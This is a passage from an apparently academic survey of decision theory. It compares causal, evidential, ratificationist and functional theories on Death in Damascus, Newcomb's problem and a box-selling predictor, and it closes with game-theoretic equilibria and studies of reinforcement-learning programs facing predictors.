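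Levinstein and Soares concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case aimed at every standard version. In this case, the traveler can also climb Mount Olympus, and Death predicts perfectly where she will go.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

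Dying on Olympus is worth $500 to her because she then gets to talk with the gods. Both cities are worth more than Olympus wherever Death is, so a causal theorist won't climb, although climbers end up with $500 and everyone else gets nothing. This result is unlikely to persuade anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking one box is also worse whatever the predictor did. The coin is harder for them to dismiss because neither city is better than tossing in every state. If Death is in the city she would have chosen, going there means certain death, while tossing gives her a chance to survive.

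Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs an account of what would be true if a procedure had an output that it doesn't in fact have, and of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together. Without one, it isn't always clear whether FDT recommends paying for the coin. They say that if Death is reliable, his prediction depends on the traveler's procedure, whatever method Death uses. But they also discuss a predictor in Newcomb's problem who goes only by eye color, knowing that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. They say that his prediction doesn't depend on a blue-eyed agent's procedure, so she should take both boxes. If Death foresaw tie-breaks from a trait like eye color, FDT would seem to recommend against paying for the coin, as CDT does.

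### Lu's doubts about the prediction

Lu denies that buying the coin is the only rational choice. If the traveler's own mind can serve as a chance device, as Harper thought, she would be paying for something she can have for free. She could also toss the penny she would have given the merchant. Harper assumed Death could not foresee the outcome of any chance device, inside the agent's head or outside it. Ahmed's case requires Death to foresee how her mind breaks a tie but not how the merchant's coin lands, and Lu asks how that could be possible.

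Death might fit statistical models to her past behavior. Lu objects that meeting Death is so unlike anything else in her life that her old habits may not carry over. She also can't have a record of earlier meetings that supports his reputation. If he had predicted her correctly before, she would be dead, and if she had escaped him many times, she would have no reason to think he predicts her well.

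This is a fair objection to the story about Death, but it does little to protect the buyer. The seller's customers survive, so he can learn from how they choose when they are torn, much as the rock-paper-scissors bot learns from its opponents' moves.

Lu's second possibility is that Death knows all of the traveler's beliefs and desires and simulates her reasoning. Lu argues that even a perfect simulation would reach only the equilibrium. What she does after that seems random to her, so simulating her deliberation wouldn't reveal it.

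The argument has a gap, because a process can seem random to the traveler only because she can't observe it. A simulation that included whatever breaks the tie in her brain could still predict her. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that one could in principle emulate an atom-by-atom copy of any physical agent that chooses deterministically, and so predict its choice. A predictor could also predict a computer program that breaks ties with a pseudo-random number generator if he knew the program's code and the generator's starting value, so Ahmed's case is coherent for such a program. Neither method would help him predict a truly indeterministic coin.

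It is less clear that the case is coherent for people. That depends on whether a chancy process breaks the tie, as Schwarz has assumed, or being undecided is just being uncertain what one will do, as Arntzenius seems to think. If the process is chancy in the same way as the merchant's coin, Death can't predict it any better than he can predict the coin, and the traveler should not pay for the coin. If she is merely uncertain, Death may know more than she does about what she will do, and the coin then gives her an unpredictability that her indecision does not.

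### If Death really can foresee the tie-break

Lu thinks the traveler should refuse the coin even if Death has this ability, and argues for this with two penalty-kick examples. In the first, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's face and muscles. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot by sending a current through her body, which leaves a small scar. She should use it at the moment she kicks. CDT also implies this, because the goalkeeper hasn't yet made his prediction and the gadget stops him from making a good one.

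The second goalkeeper is just as successful, but he predicts the kick when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now scar the kicker without helping him. Death also made his prediction in advance, so Lu concludes that people who want the coin are confusing Death's case with the first goalkeeper's.

Lu's comparison shows why the time of the prediction matters to a causal theorist, but it is unlikely to convince anyone else. Suppose the second goalkeeper can't foresee what the gadget will do. Kickers who use it will then score about half the time, and kickers who don't will score about once in a hundred attempts. An evidentialist who knows these rates will use the gadget against both goalkeepers. Saying that the second kicker gets only a scar assumes that she should ignore them, and Ahmed disputes that.

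Solomon argues that a causal theorist should plausibly be indifferent to the coin if it is free and Death can't even foresee that she will use it. If she goes straight to Aleppo, her objective chance of dying is either 1 or 0, depending on what Death predicted, and she doesn't know which. The coin makes that chance 1/2, which is better for her if Death is in Aleppo and worse if he isn't. At equilibrium she thinks these two cases equally likely.

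Solomon's reasoning is sound for someone who doesn't know which city she will choose and ignores what her choice will tell her. But the traveler also knows that if she goes to Aleppo without the coin, Death will almost certainly be there. She can work this out before she leaves, and the coin would then have been far more likely to help her than hurt her. Solomon accepts that some readers will still see the case as a problem for CDT.

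Lu concedes that causal theorists will do badly if the case is possible and they can't randomize for free, but blames the situation rather than the theory, because a demon could equally well punish people for deliberating as CDT requires. This reply works better in Newcomb's problem, where the opaque box is usually empty before a two-boxer chooses. It is weaker here because Death treats nobody worse for being a causal theorist. The merchant offers everyone the same coin at the same price, and there is always a city where the traveler would survive.

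If the seller can predict how the buyer will break a tie but not how a coin will land, she is in the position Ahmed describes. If deciding to toss gives her no further evidence about the prediction, an evidentialist would pay up to about 69 cents to let a coin choose between the boxes, because without it she would buy neither and get nothing. A causal decision theorist at equilibrium values each box as highly as the toss, so she would pay nothing for the coin. She picks a box herself and loses money on average.

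## Whether randomizing defeats the seller or moves the loss

A causal decision theorist won't pay for a coin to toss, but she has no objection to using a free one. In the standard offer, if the seller can't foresee how the coin will land, he loses at least 50 cents per toss on average, whatever he predicted. Changing the prize doesn't help him, because he has to offer more than $2 to be sure of tempting a causal theorist, and a buyer who tosses makes money on average at any such prize.

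CDT doesn't require her to toss, though. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she will consider tossing only when the boxes look equally good, and even then she may just as well pick the one that comes first alphabetically. Only ratificationists have to toss, because it is their one stable choice. The seller can also still profit if a few customers toss. If he makes 25 cents from everyone who picks a box unaided and loses 50 cents to everyone who tosses, he comes out ahead as long as fewer than a third of his customers toss.

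### A seller with a slight edge

The coin protects her only if the seller can't foresee it at all. If he predicts her box correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) still tempts her and makes him money. With ε = 0.05 and a prize of $2.10, she loses 5.5 cents a sale on average. His average profit rises toward 2ε dollars, or 10 cents here, as he lowers the prize toward $2.

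Many substitutes for a coin give the seller an edge of this size. A buyer may think she chooses evenly but take B1 60% of the time. At the $2.10 prize, she then loses an average of 16 cents a sale to a seller who always guesses B1. Neal describes a person who randomizes in her head by adding up the digits of her phone number and taking one box if the total is even. The method seems random to her because she doesn't know the total until she adds it up, but anyone who knows her number and her rule can work it out beforehand.

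She needs a random result that is independent of whatever the seller uses to predict her. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* illustrates this with a predictor who simulates the buyer. If the real and simulated buyers can randomize independently, the best policy to adopt in advance is to toss a coin to choose a box, which is also the only policy that the paper's version of CDT supports. If they share a single source of randomness, the real buyer always opens the box that her copy chose, and it is empty. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) similarly treats simulation that reveals a player's actual move as a much stronger assumption than simulation of a player who can still randomize unpredictably.

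### A seller who predicts the toss

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty if he predicts that the buyer will let a chance device, such as a coin, decide. He needs to predict only her decision to use the coin, not how it will land, and he may be able to do that as well as he predicts any other decision. Suppose, for simplicity, that he always knows whether she will buy B1, buy B2, toss a fair coin between them or decline. Each row of the table shows what her four options are worth to her once she has made the decision on the left.

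| Having decided on | B1 | B2 | Toss | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −$1 | $2 | $0.50 | $0 |
| B2 | $2 | −$1 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Toss | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | $0 |
| Decline | $2 | $2 | $2 | $0 |

In every row, some other option is better than the one she decided on, so she has no ratifiable option even with a coin. In the standard offer, tossing the coin was ratifiable because deciding to toss it was not in itself evidence of anything. Here, that decision is evidence that both boxes are empty. An evidentialist compares the figures on the diagonal and declines the offer.

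Arntzenius and Joyce ask for credences in equilibrium, and the buyer can find some. Suppose she is 2/3 confident that she will toss and 1/3 confident that she will decline. Each box is then full with probability 1/3, so buying it is worth 1/3 × $3 − $1 = $0. Tossing and declining are also worth $0, so she has no reason to change her mind. But by her own credences, she should expect to lose about 67 cents on average, because she gets nothing if she declines and pays a dollar for a box that is certainly empty if she tosses.

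There are many other equilibria, and all of them are worse for her. The table gives three.

| Credences in B1, B2, tossing and declining | Apparent value of a box or a toss | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2/3, 1/3 | $0 | −$0.67 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | $0 | −$1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | $0.50 | −$1 |

Arntzenius's rule, which selects the equilibrium with the highest utility, picks the last row, where she is certain to buy and find nothing. In the standard offer, the seller had to foresee which box she would take. Against a buyer who tosses a coin, he needs only to foresee that she will toss it. If he fails to foresee a toss and fills one box as usual, she gains 50 cents on average, but if he foresees it, she loses $1. He therefore makes money from people who toss if he foresees more than a third of their tosses.

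A causal theorist who acts on her initial credences may avoid the loss, as Oesterheld and Conitzer concede. Let t be her credence that the seller predicted a toss. At least one box is full with probability 1 − t, so the better-looking box is full with probability at least (1 − t)/2. She is therefore sure to be tempted only if t is below 1/3. Above that, she may decline because she thinks the boxes are too likely to be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the seller could raise the prize. To be sure of tempting her, it has to be more than $2/(1 − t), which is $4 if t is 1/2 and $20 if t is 0.9. But a larger prize makes each wrong prediction cost him more. With a $20 prize, he makes money only if fewer than one in twenty of the boxes he sells are full.

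She can avoid an expected loss if the seller punishes randomizing less severely. Suppose he can't detect randomizing directly but runs two independent simulations of her. If they choose differently, he leaves both boxes empty, and if they agree, he fills the boxes as usual. A buyer who always tosses a fair coin to pick a box loses 25 cents on average, because the simulations disagree half the time. But she can instead use a device that selects each box with probability of about 0.24 and otherwise has her decline. Each box is then full with probability 1/3, so buying and declining both have an expected value of $0 and the mixture is ratifiable.

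She also actually breaks even, because the seller can't foresee the outcome of her device. Such a ratifiable mixture can't lose her money on average, since declining always pays $0 and she would prefer it to anything worth less. Neal finds a similar role for randomizing in Newcomb's problem, where a participant may do best by choosing at random if the predictor relies on several somewhat unreliable simulations.

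This way out fails if the seller reacts to any use of chance. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a related case in which a demon poisons a bottle of wine if he predicts that the agent will drink it with any probability above zero. Unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, leaving it is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy to adopt in advance is never to drink. But if she is certain that she won't drink, she is also certain that the wine is safe, so CDT tells her to drink it. Suspecting that she is the demon's simulation doesn't help, because her choice would then only determine whether he poisons a bottle that nobody is going to drink.

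### A seller who watches for the toss

In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's variants, the seller watches the buyer instead of predicting whether she will randomize. He removes the money if he sees her take out a coin or detects the brain activity of someone reciting a counting rhyme. Otherwise he fills the boxes according to his prediction of what she will buy. Her tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT takes that into account. If he is certain to notice a toss, its causal expected utility is −$1, and she would rather decline to buy.

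She therefore doesn't use the coin and faces the original problem again. One box still looks worth at least 50 cents, so she buys it and loses 25 cents on average.

The seller doesn't need to be a good observer either. Let w be the probability that he notices a toss, and suppose he has filled one box. Tossing then earns her $1.50 × (1 − w) − $1 on average, which is positive as long as w is below 1/3. But a causal theorist won't toss the coin if w is above zero. If w is 0.01, the risk of being noticed lowers her average gain from tossing to 48.5 cents, just as a fee of 1.5 cents would. The better-looking box seems worth at least 50 cents to her, so she picks a box herself and loses money.

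### Whether such sellers are far-fetched

Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting whether someone is randomizing is harder than predicting her choice, and in one respect it is easier, since tossing a coin takes visible effort. This counts against a defender of CDT who might say that nobody can tell whether another person is randomizing. When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, he already specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he foresees that the agent will randomize.

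Neal thinks this rule is unmotivated. He says it would be just as odd to withhold the million from anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. His complaint is reasonable when applied to Newcomb's predictor, who is giving money away and has no obvious reason to care how people decide. But the seller has a reason to care, because he loses at least 50 cents on average to every customer whose coin toss he fails to foresee.

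The seller treats everyone who tosses alike, whether they follow CDT, EDT or no theory at all. Anyone who declines to buy loses nothing, however she reached that decision. Both facts count against the objection that the seller is unfair because he punishes people for the way they decide. That may seem similar to punishing people for following a particular decision theory, and any theory does badly in a problem that does so.

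Ratificationists have a more interesting reply: an agent should be able to randomize without anyone being able to predict whether she is randomizing. She can't do this by tossing one coin to decide whether to toss another, because Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller empties the boxes if he predicts that her choice will vary with a chance device, and a choice that depends on two coins still does. Her reliance on chance has to be unpredictable from the start. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a person who assumes this might as well say that Newcomb's problem is impossible. This goes a little too far, since someone might be predictable in most choices and still manage to hide this one. But the reply assumes that the buyer can hide her reliance on chance, and nothing in CDT gives her that ability.

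An example of Neal's shows how a seller's good record could conceal a weakness. Suppose everyone who faces Newcomb's problem randomizes, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who knows she has settled on 0.8 can work out that he predicted one box, so the number of boxes she then takes tells her nothing more about the prediction.

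The same thing could happen to the seller. Suppose half his customers buy B1 with probability 0.75 and B2 otherwise, and the other half do the reverse. If he recognizes each customer's leaning and fills the box she is less likely to buy, he is right 75% of the time, as in the standard offer. But a customer who knows that she leans towards B1 can infer that B2 contains $3, and make $2 by buying it. The seller is accurate only because his customers don't act on what they know about their own leanings.

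### The tickle defense

This suggests that a buyer might escape by getting to know herself well enough. Philosophers call the general idea the tickle defense. Huttegger explains the name with the example of an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million is in the opaque box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further information about the box. Eells argued that an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, has the same effect.

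Eells wanted to show that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Skyrms found that it might not. In his model, an evidentialist's act becomes uninformative only as she becomes certain what she will do. Before then, she can get stuck at a point where both acts look equally good.

Huttegger's model lets her keep learning at that point. It tracks three quantities: her credence that she will take both boxes, her credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and her credence that it is there given that she takes both. She becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher conditional expectation. Meanwhile, the two conditional credences move towards each other as she learns about her inclinations, and if they become equal, they stay equal.

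She may lean towards taking only one box at first. With the usual prizes, she keeps leaning that way until the two conditional credences differ by less than $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. Taking both boxes then has the higher conditional expectation, and she ends up certain that she will take both.

Applied to the standard offer, this model makes an evidentialist buy a box. Her credence that B1 is full starts at 0.25 given that she buys it and 0.875 given that she doesn't. If the two credences move towards each other at the same rate, they meet at 0.5625, where buying B1 has an expected profit of about 69 cents. She prefers buying to declining once the lower credence passes 1/3, when only about a quarter of the gap has closed. In Newcomb's problem, nearly all of the gap must close before her preference changes.

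Deliberation of this kind makes the evidentialist agree with the causal theorist, but it doesn't change what the seller knows. If he can only guess what a buyer who knows herself this well will do, both buyers make money on average, and their optimism is justified. If he still predicts 75% of their purchases, both lose 25 cents on average, and deliberation has led the evidentialist to buy when she would sensibly have refused. The model describes how her credences might change, but it can't establish that the new ones are accurate.

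*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) shows that the model's results are also less definite when decisions are unstable. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and fleeing to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. Let a be the traveler's credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and b her credence that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10a and fleeing is worth 9 − 10b, so she is indifferent when a + b = 0.9.

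Khan's most natural assumption is that a and b approach each other in equal steps. Their sum then never changes, so the traveler's starting point determines what she ends up certain she will do. If the sum is above 0.9, she will stay, and if it is below 0.9, she will flee. For example, if a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, the sum is 1, so she ends up certain that she will stay.

A causal theorist who deliberates to equilibrium ends with a credence of a little under 1/2 that she will flee. Khan gives the figure as 0.474, but it should be about 0.449 if Death is right 99% of the time. An evidentialist can reach the same credence, but only if she starts with exactly the right credences, or if her credences change along a special path at the right relative speeds. Khan concludes that an agreement between the theories that depends on such conditions looks forced. In Newcomb's problem, any process that makes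 the act uninformative leads to taking both boxes, whatever its details.

Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not remove the correlation if the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. She then believes that something other than her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she endorses is influencing her choice. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting "with integrity", and regards agents who do act with integrity as the most natural subject for decision theory.

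Integrity is hard to achieve in the standard offer, because the buyer's credences, utilities and decision rule leave her indifferent between the boxes. Huttegger assumes in a note that agents have a rule for breaking ties, and says the rule matters in unstable problems but not in Newcomb's. If the buyer knows that her rule favors B1, she expects to buy B1, so B2 looks better and the tie disappears. If she doesn't know what will break the tie, a factor hidden from her determines her purchase, and the seller may know what it is. Huttegger accepts that causal theorists can be in this position as well. Being in it doesn't change which act CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, but it can cost the buyer money in the standard offer.

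### A buyer whose code the seller knows

Oesterheld and Conitzer's deterministic computer program, whose source code the seller knows, is the clearest example of a buyer with such a hidden factor. It is also a strong counterexample to the tickle defense, because the program might have a complete record of its credences and utilities and still not have computed the result of its tie-breaking routine. The seller can compute that result in advance.

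Suppose the program could run its tie-breaking routine before choosing. If doing so had no drawback, Joyce's principle of Full Information would seem to require it, because the result is evidence about which box is full. But if the routine returned B1, the program would expect B1 to be empty and would prefer B2. The program can remain indifferent between the boxes only while it lacks information that the seller has.

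A programmer could connect the program to a source of genuine randomness, such as radioactive decay, and have it choose between the boxes at random. A seller making the standard offer would then lose at least 50 cents a sale on average, even with the full source code. But the instruction to randomize is part of that code, so a seller who leaves both boxes empty for buyers who randomize can read it and take a dollar from the program every time, though he can't take anything from a program whose code tells it to decline.

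## The offer as a game between buyer and seller

A defender of CDT might say that the buyer is playing a game, and that game theory already explains how to play it. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. One wins if the coins show the same face, and the other wins if they don't. A player loses if her opponent can guess her choice, so the usual advice is to show each face half the time. The buyer similarly wants a box the seller did not expect her to choose. If she loses money only because she ignores this advice, we may learn little about CDT from her losses.

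### A seller who cannot predict

Suppose the seller has no forecast and just decides which boxes to fill. The table gives the buyer's gain. The game is zero-sum, so the seller loses whatever the buyer gains.

| | $3 in B1 only | $3 in B2 only | $3 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As before, tossing a fair coin to choose a box gains her 50 cents on average when he fills one box, and $2 when he fills both. He can limit her average gain to 50 cents by filling one box at random. These strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If she buys when he fills one box, her result is 50 cents plus or minus $1.50, so the game is matching pennies for a stake of $1.50, except that the seller also pays her 50 cents to play.

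No seller would make the offer on these terms, even with any other prize large enough to be sure of tempting a causal theorist. If the seller may also leave both boxes empty, the buyer declines in every equilibrium and the seller earns nothing.

The same 50 cents appeared in the proof that CDT recommends buying, as the lowest value that the better-looking box can have. The two amounts match because, by the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, this lowest value, taken over all probabilities for the seller's acts, equals the highest average the buyer can guarantee herself by randomizing. Her optimism would be justified if the contents of the boxes were independent of her purchase.

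A game theorist could represent the seller's forecast by adding a column where he fills the boxes based on his prediction. Buying either box is worth −$0.25 in that column, so declining becomes the only strategy that never loses money on average. But the contents in that column vary with her purchase, as if she moved first, and a causal theorist can't accept this because the seller filled the boxes yesterday. So game theory doesn't justify picking a box and losing money, since the seller loses money in a game where he can't predict her, and her best strategy is to decline in a game where he responds to her choice.

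*On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017) traces the dispute to Nash equilibrium's assumption that the players' decisions are independent. Two decisions can be correlated even if neither causes the other, though many people find independence obvious because a decision can't affect what has already happened.

### When deliberation leads to a Nash equilibrium

Arntzenius borrows a result from Skyrms that seems to support the comparison with games. If each player deliberates as in Skyrms's model and treats the other players' acts as states of the world, then under certain conditions the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. The players must start with the same credences about what everyone will do, and these credences must make the players' acts independent, so that the probability of any combination of acts is the product of their separate probabilities.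 Each player must also know the others' rules for revising their credences and use those rules to update her own credences about their acts.

Arntzenius calls these strong assumptions. Without them, each player may reach an equilibrium of her own, but the players' choices together may not form a Nash equilibrium. The shared starting point and the known rules keep the players from settling on parts of different equilibria. Independence also makes the causal and evidential versions of his theory agree, because a player's own act is then no evidence of what anyone else will do.

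The buyer and seller could share their starting credences and each know how the other deliberates, but the standard offer rules out independence between the buyer's choice and the seller's prediction. At her equilibrium, the buyer has a credence of 0.5 that she will buy B1 and 0.4375 that the seller predicted B1. If the two were independent, her credence in both would be 0.5 × 0.4375, or about 0.22, but it is 0.375.

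The buyer's credence of 1/2 that she will buy each box matches her strategy in the Nash equilibrium, but that probability can describe either her own beliefs or her opponent's. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, suggests that a player in matching pennies may know which face he will show, and that the probability of 1/2 then describes his opponent's beliefs about him. On this reading, the opponent's uncertainty protects the player, and his own does not. The buyer in the standard offer lacks this protection because the seller isn't evenly uncertain about which box she will buy, even though she is.

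### Correlated equilibrium

Nash equilibrium excludes correlated acts, but Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows them. A hypothetical mediator draws a combination of acts from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two players each choose to yield or press on. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both press on. If only one yields, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the mediator never tells both to press on and gives each of the other three combinations a probability of 1/3. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or press on. She expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from pressing on, so she obeys. A player who hears "press on" knows the other will yield, so she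 also obeys, because she prefers 7 to 6. Each player gets 5 on average, and no mixture of the game's Nash equilibria gives both that much.

Let p(j, k) be the probability that the mediator selects act j for the buyer and act k for the seller, and let h(j, k) be her payoff. Her side of the condition is that, for every act j and every alternative m,

the sum over k of [h(j, k) − h(m, k)] × p(j, k) ≥ 0.

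We can test the standard offer by treating the buyer's pick as a recommendation. At her equilibrium, the probability that she buys B1 is 0.375 with only B2 full, 0.0625 with only B1 full and 0.0625 with both full. Comparing B1 with declining gives

0.375 × (−$1) + 0.0625 × $2 + 0.0625 × $2 = −$0.125.

This is negative, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. No correlated equilibrium can give the seller a profit. A buyer who expected to lose money by following a recommendation to buy would decline, so she must at least break even on average. Aumann notes that in any two-person zero-sum game, every correlated equilibrium is a combination of pairs of optimal strategies. When the seller must fill at least one box, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, in which he loses 50 cents.

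The seller does not profit under the weaker concept of coarse correlated equilibrium either. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) explains that under this concept a player can either commit to one act in advance or always follow the recommendation. A buyer who always follows the recommendation loses 25 cents on average, so she would rather commit to declining.

Correlated equilibrium is closely related to ratifiability. Aumann assumes that the players start with the same probabilities, that each knows which act she is choosing, and that it is common knowledge that each maximizes expected utility given her information. He proves that the distribution of their acts is then a correlated equilibrium, and that every correlated equilibrium can arise this way. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) points out that the distribution is also a Nash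 equilibrium if the shared probabilities make the players' acts independent.

Skyrms observes that Aumann's proof depends on ratifiability, although Aumann doesn't use the term. Skyrms's result about agents who know how they will respond to new information implies that each player is certain she will choose a ratifiable act. If someone privately told her which act it would be, she would have no reason to choose a different one.

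A buyer without a coin has no ratifiable act, so she can't satisfy all of Aumann's assumptions. Skyrms uses a "mean demon" to show what must be given up. An agent loses 50 if she chooses the first of two acts and the demon predicted it, 100 if she chooses the second and he predicted it, and nothing otherwise. The agent can't both be certain that she will maximize expected utility and know how she will break ties. If she doesn't know how she will break ties, she can be certain of maximizing expected utility only if her credences in the two predictions are exactly 2/3 and 1/3. Similarly, the buyer can be certain of maximizing causal expected utility only if she gives each box a credence of 1/2 and doesn't know which she will pick.

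Joyce's theory leaves her in this state. Aumann's account does not help her. He holds that a player draws conclusions from the information that led her to choose, not from the choice itself. But the evenly torn buyer has no information that favors B1, and her pick is still correlated with the prediction.

If players start with different probabilities, both sides of a zero-sum game can expect to gain. In one of Aumann's examples, each player expects to win 3, because each thinks there is a 2/3 chance of winning 9 and a 1/3 chance of losing 9. The buyer and seller also both seem to gain, since she rates her box at 69 cents and he expects to make 25 cents. But unlike Aumann's players, they agree about how often the box she buys will be empty.

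*Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* keeps the assumption that players can't causally affect each other's choices, but lets each player treat her own act as evidence about what the others do. The players then maximize conditional expected utility. A buyer who did this would expect −$0.25 from buying and $0 from declining, so she would decline, as an evidentialist would.

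### What the seller foresees

Whether an equilibrium theory protects the buyer depends on what the seller can foresee. He may foresee her actual choice, or only the probabilities with which she chooses, or he may foresee nothing and choose his best response to what he thinks a rational buyer would do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* illustrates the difference between foreseeing acts and foreseeing probabilities with a robot that chooses uniformly at random. An opponent who can simulate the robot's actual move wins every time, while one who learns only its probabilities still has to guess.

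Suppose the buyer always buys a box, and the seller fills only the one he doesn't expect her to buy. The table gives her average result for different probabilities of buying B1.

| What the seller does | B1 50% of the time | B1 60% of the time | B1 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees her purchase 75% of the time | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Foresees her probabilities and fills the less likely box | $0.50 | $0.20 | −$1.00 |
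| Foresees her probabilities and draws a guess from them | $0.50 | $0.44 | −$1.00 |
| Foresees nothing and fills a box at random | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Arntzenius's and Joyce's theories are safe against a seller who foresees nothing. They are also safe against one who foresees only the buyer's probabilities, as long as her credences about her purchase match her real chances of making it. She then learns nothing more about his guess from her purchase, so the value she expects from a box is what she will get on average. Since she could decline for $0, she won't buy at an expected loss. Even if her real chances are uneven, she loses money on average against a seller who fills the less likely box only if she buys the same box more than two-thirds of the time.

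Neither theory is safe against a seller who foresees her purchase. Ratificationism is safe if she has a coin whose outcome he can't foresee, because he can then predict only the probabilities of her choices. A seller who claims only to choose his best response may also be able to foresee her purchase. For example, if he knows that she follows CDT and breaks ties alphabetically, he can work out that she will buy B1.

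Armstrong (2017), in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, makes a similar distinction with two versions of Death. The amounts are those in *Functional Decision Theory* divided by 1,000, so survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Death foresees where the traveler will go, while "Average Death" foresees only the traveler's probabilities and draws a city from them independently. Let x be the probability that the traveler flees and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo. If the two are independent, the traveler's expected utility is

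1,000 × [x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y] − x.

On Joyce's theory, the traveler holds y fixed while considering changes to x. The traveler is indifferent when 999 − 2,000y = 0, so at equilibrium x and y are both 0.4995. The expected utility then seems to be $499.50, which is correct against Average Death but not against Death. Joyce's theory gives the same advice in both cases.

Armstrong said in an earlier post, *Statistical Death in Damascus*, that Joyce's theory and functional decision theory agree exactly about the weaker Death. He has since marked the post as erroneous because he set x equal to y before differentiating instead of afterwards. Setting them equal first gives x = 0.49975, which is the best policy against Average Death but not the one Joyce's theory recommends. The traveler loses only about a hundredth of a cent by following Joyce's theory.

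The error can matter more in the seller's offer. Suppose he draws his guess from the buyer's probabilities and always adds 60 cents to B1. At equilibrium she buys B1 with probability 0.6 and gains 80 cents on average. If she bought B1 with probability 0.55 instead, she would gain 81.5 cents on average, because he would guess her purchase correctly less often. A buyer who follows an equilibrium theory can therefore avoid a loss but still earn less than she could.

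Armstrong also argues that a small change to the problem should make Joyce's theory recommend staying in Damascus. Instead of a city, the traveler chooses a number X between 0 and 1, and he flees if a random number comes out below X. Death foresees both numbers. Armstrong has the traveler value each choice of X at −X dollars because Death will adjust to it, so the best choice is 0. But a causal theorist can reject this valuation. A traveler who is sure of choosing 0 thinks Death is already in Damascus, so he values choosing 1, and fleeing, at $999. Armstrong anticipates the complaint that his reasoning is no longer causal and replies that looking for an equilibrium has already compromised CDT. Joyce would deny that it has, since his traveler uses beliefs about what he will do only as evidence of where Death is.

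### Programs that learn from their results

An agent might also learn how to deal with a predictor by trial and error. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study programs that estimate the average reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The rewards can depend directly on a program's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its acts. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars that other drivers cut off because they know the cars drive cautiously.

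Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program's estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Under any other policy, the program would find a better act and choose it more often. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In their version, a program that settles on taking both boxes earns 5 per round, while one that always took one box would earn 10.

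Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a program may never settle on it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that takes the best-looking act except for occasional experiments can't do this, because it always strongly favors one city. A program that varies its probabilities more smoothly can do better. When death in Aleppo was worth 5 instead of 0, such programs reliably learned to go there two-thirds of the time if they reduced their experimenting slowly enough.

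Smoother mixing doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, but a program that comes close to that policy learns to move away from it. They prove that a broad class of programs almost surely never settles on it. In another case, a program plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies its probabilities, and the program gains 1 for a win but loses 10 for a defeat. In their experiments, the programs kept switching between acts, and one type did so in longer and longer cycles. They conjecture that these programs never settle.

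These results apply to predictors who foresee a policy. Bell and colleagues note that if a predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the program can't randomize unpredictably, the task becomes an ordinary learning problem. A program would learn to decline the standard offer because buying either box loses an average of 25 cents. This fits an earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), in which simple programs facing Newcomb's problem learned to take the act with the highest expected reward.

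A program that can't randomize evenly may still avoid steady losses to a seller who foresees its policy. Suppose it keeps a plain average of its results from each box and stops buying a box once that average falls below zero. If it then declines for a while, the seller fills both boxes, so an occasional trial purchase earns $2 and leads it to buy again. The program keeps alternating between buying and declining, but its average from each box stays close to zero. A causal theorist could keep the same records and still buy, because she already accepts that her purchases lose money on average.

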